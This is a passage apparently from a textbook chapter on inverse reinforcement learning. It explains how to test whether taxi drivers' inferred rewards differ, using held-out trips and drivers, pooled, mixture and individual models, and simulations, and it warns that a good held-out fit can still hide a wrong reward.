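1. Set some drivers aside completely. From each of the others, set aside some trips, preferably whole weeks.
2. Fit several models to the remaining trips: a pooled model, one with shared weights and individual inverse temperatures, one with several types, and one with individual weights.
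3. Compare the log-likelihood of the set-aside trips by familiar drivers.
4. Compare the log-likelihood of the new drivers' complete records.
5. Simulate every driver's trips from the pooled model, and compare the spread between simulated drivers with the real spread.
6. Repeat the comparison with different numbers of types.

The intermediate models help show how the agents differ. For a fleet of 25 taxi drivers and 22 features, a pooled model has 22 weights and fully separate models have 550. A model with shared weights and individual inverse temperatures has only 46 parameters. If it predicts as well as the separate models, the drivers' weights are roughly proportional, like Clara's and Emma's. If the separate models predict clearly better, some drivers probably differ as Nina does. When agents interact, the analyst should also repeat the comparison under more than one interaction model,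 because the wrong one can make the agents' weights appear to differ.

In the town where drivers are divided between weights of 3 and −1 on the river view, the pooled model gives a new trip by a driver already in the data an average log-likelihood of −0.67. Accurate individual weights raise this to −0.39, making each trip about a third more probable on average.

Individual weights can't be used to predict the choices of drivers the analyst has never seen, so step 4 compares the pooled model with the mixture. It must score each driver's trips together, because both models give the river road a probability of 0.61 on a single trip. For three river trips in a row by one driver, the pooled model gives 0.23 and the mixture gives 0.44. The test drivers also must not appear in the data used to fit the models, as some of the test pedestrians at the campus crossing may have.

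Step 5 is necessary because the pooled fit reproduces average behaviour by design. With ten trips per driver in the divided town, the share of river trips has a standard deviation of 36 percentage points across drivers, while the pooled model predicts 15. The analyst should simulate the whole dataset many times from the pooled model and count how often the simulated spread is at least as large as the real one. Each simulated driver needs the same origins, destinations and number of trips as the corresponding real driver, or differences in circumstances will look like differences in taste.

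In step 6, she adds types until another type no longer makes new drivers' records more probable. She needs several random starts for each number of types, and the best number may not match the number of real groups.

### Identical drivers who look different

Suppose every driver in a town takes the river road with probability 0.6, and each records ten trips. By chance, about one driver in six will take it at least eight times, and another one in six at most four times. If we fit a model to each driver separately, a driver with eight river trips gets an estimated weight of 1.39 on the view and a driver with four gets −0.41, although everyone's true weight is 0.41. An analyst who looked only at these estimates would conclude that one group strongly likes the view and another dislikes it.

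Judging the fits by their likelihood on the trips used for fitting makes this mistake worse, because extra weights can only increase that likelihood. With plenty of trips per driver, each unnecessary individual weight raises the log-likelihood of those trips by about 0.5 on average and lowers that of an equally large set of new trips by about the same amount. For 22 weights, the apparent gain is 11 units per driver. With few trips, separate fits do even worse on new data. If a driver took the river road on all ten recorded mornings, her own fit gives the other road a probability of zero, so a single new trip on that road makes the likelihood of her new data zero. Partial pooling prevents these zero probabilities.

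Trips that are not independent can also mislead. If roadworks close the river road for a week, drivers who record most of their trips that week will appear to dislike the road. Setting aside whole weeks for testing prevents the model from scoring better on one day of the closure because it was trained on another.

A test that finds no differences between drivers does not prove that they are alike. Suppose their true probabilities of taking the river road average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If each driver makes ten trips, the standard deviation of their recorded river-road shares would be 16.2 points, compared with 15.5 for identical drivers. An estimate from 25 drivers is typically off by about 2 points, so this 0.7-point difference would be too small to detect.

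### Good predictions from a wrong reward

Even a model that passes all these tests may have the wrong reward. The fit that added 5 to the left turn predicts every new trip on the old map as well as the true reward does, so held-out data from that map cannot reveal the error. If individual models predict better, the drivers differ in some way, but the difference could be in their tastes, beliefs, skill or a feature that the analyst did not measure.

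The auctions that Fu and colleagues simulated show how a learned reward can look better than it is when tested only against the original opponents. Against those opponents, a bidder using the neural network's reward earned 0.223 on average, compared with 0.208 when she copied the recorded strategy. Against the new opponents described earlier, she earned less with the learned reward than by copying. The differences are small compared with the variation between repetitions, but the results from the original auction did not show that the learned reward would lose its advantage.

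To test the reward itself, an analyst should hold out conditions as well as trips. She can fit the model to the months before a road closure and predict the months after it, or fit it to play against some opponents and predict play against others. The remaining candidate rewards must predict different behavior under the new conditions. For example, the tunnel with no turns would distinguish drivers who care only about minutes from drivers who care only about turns, but a route with 5 more minutes and 2 more turns than the back streets would not.
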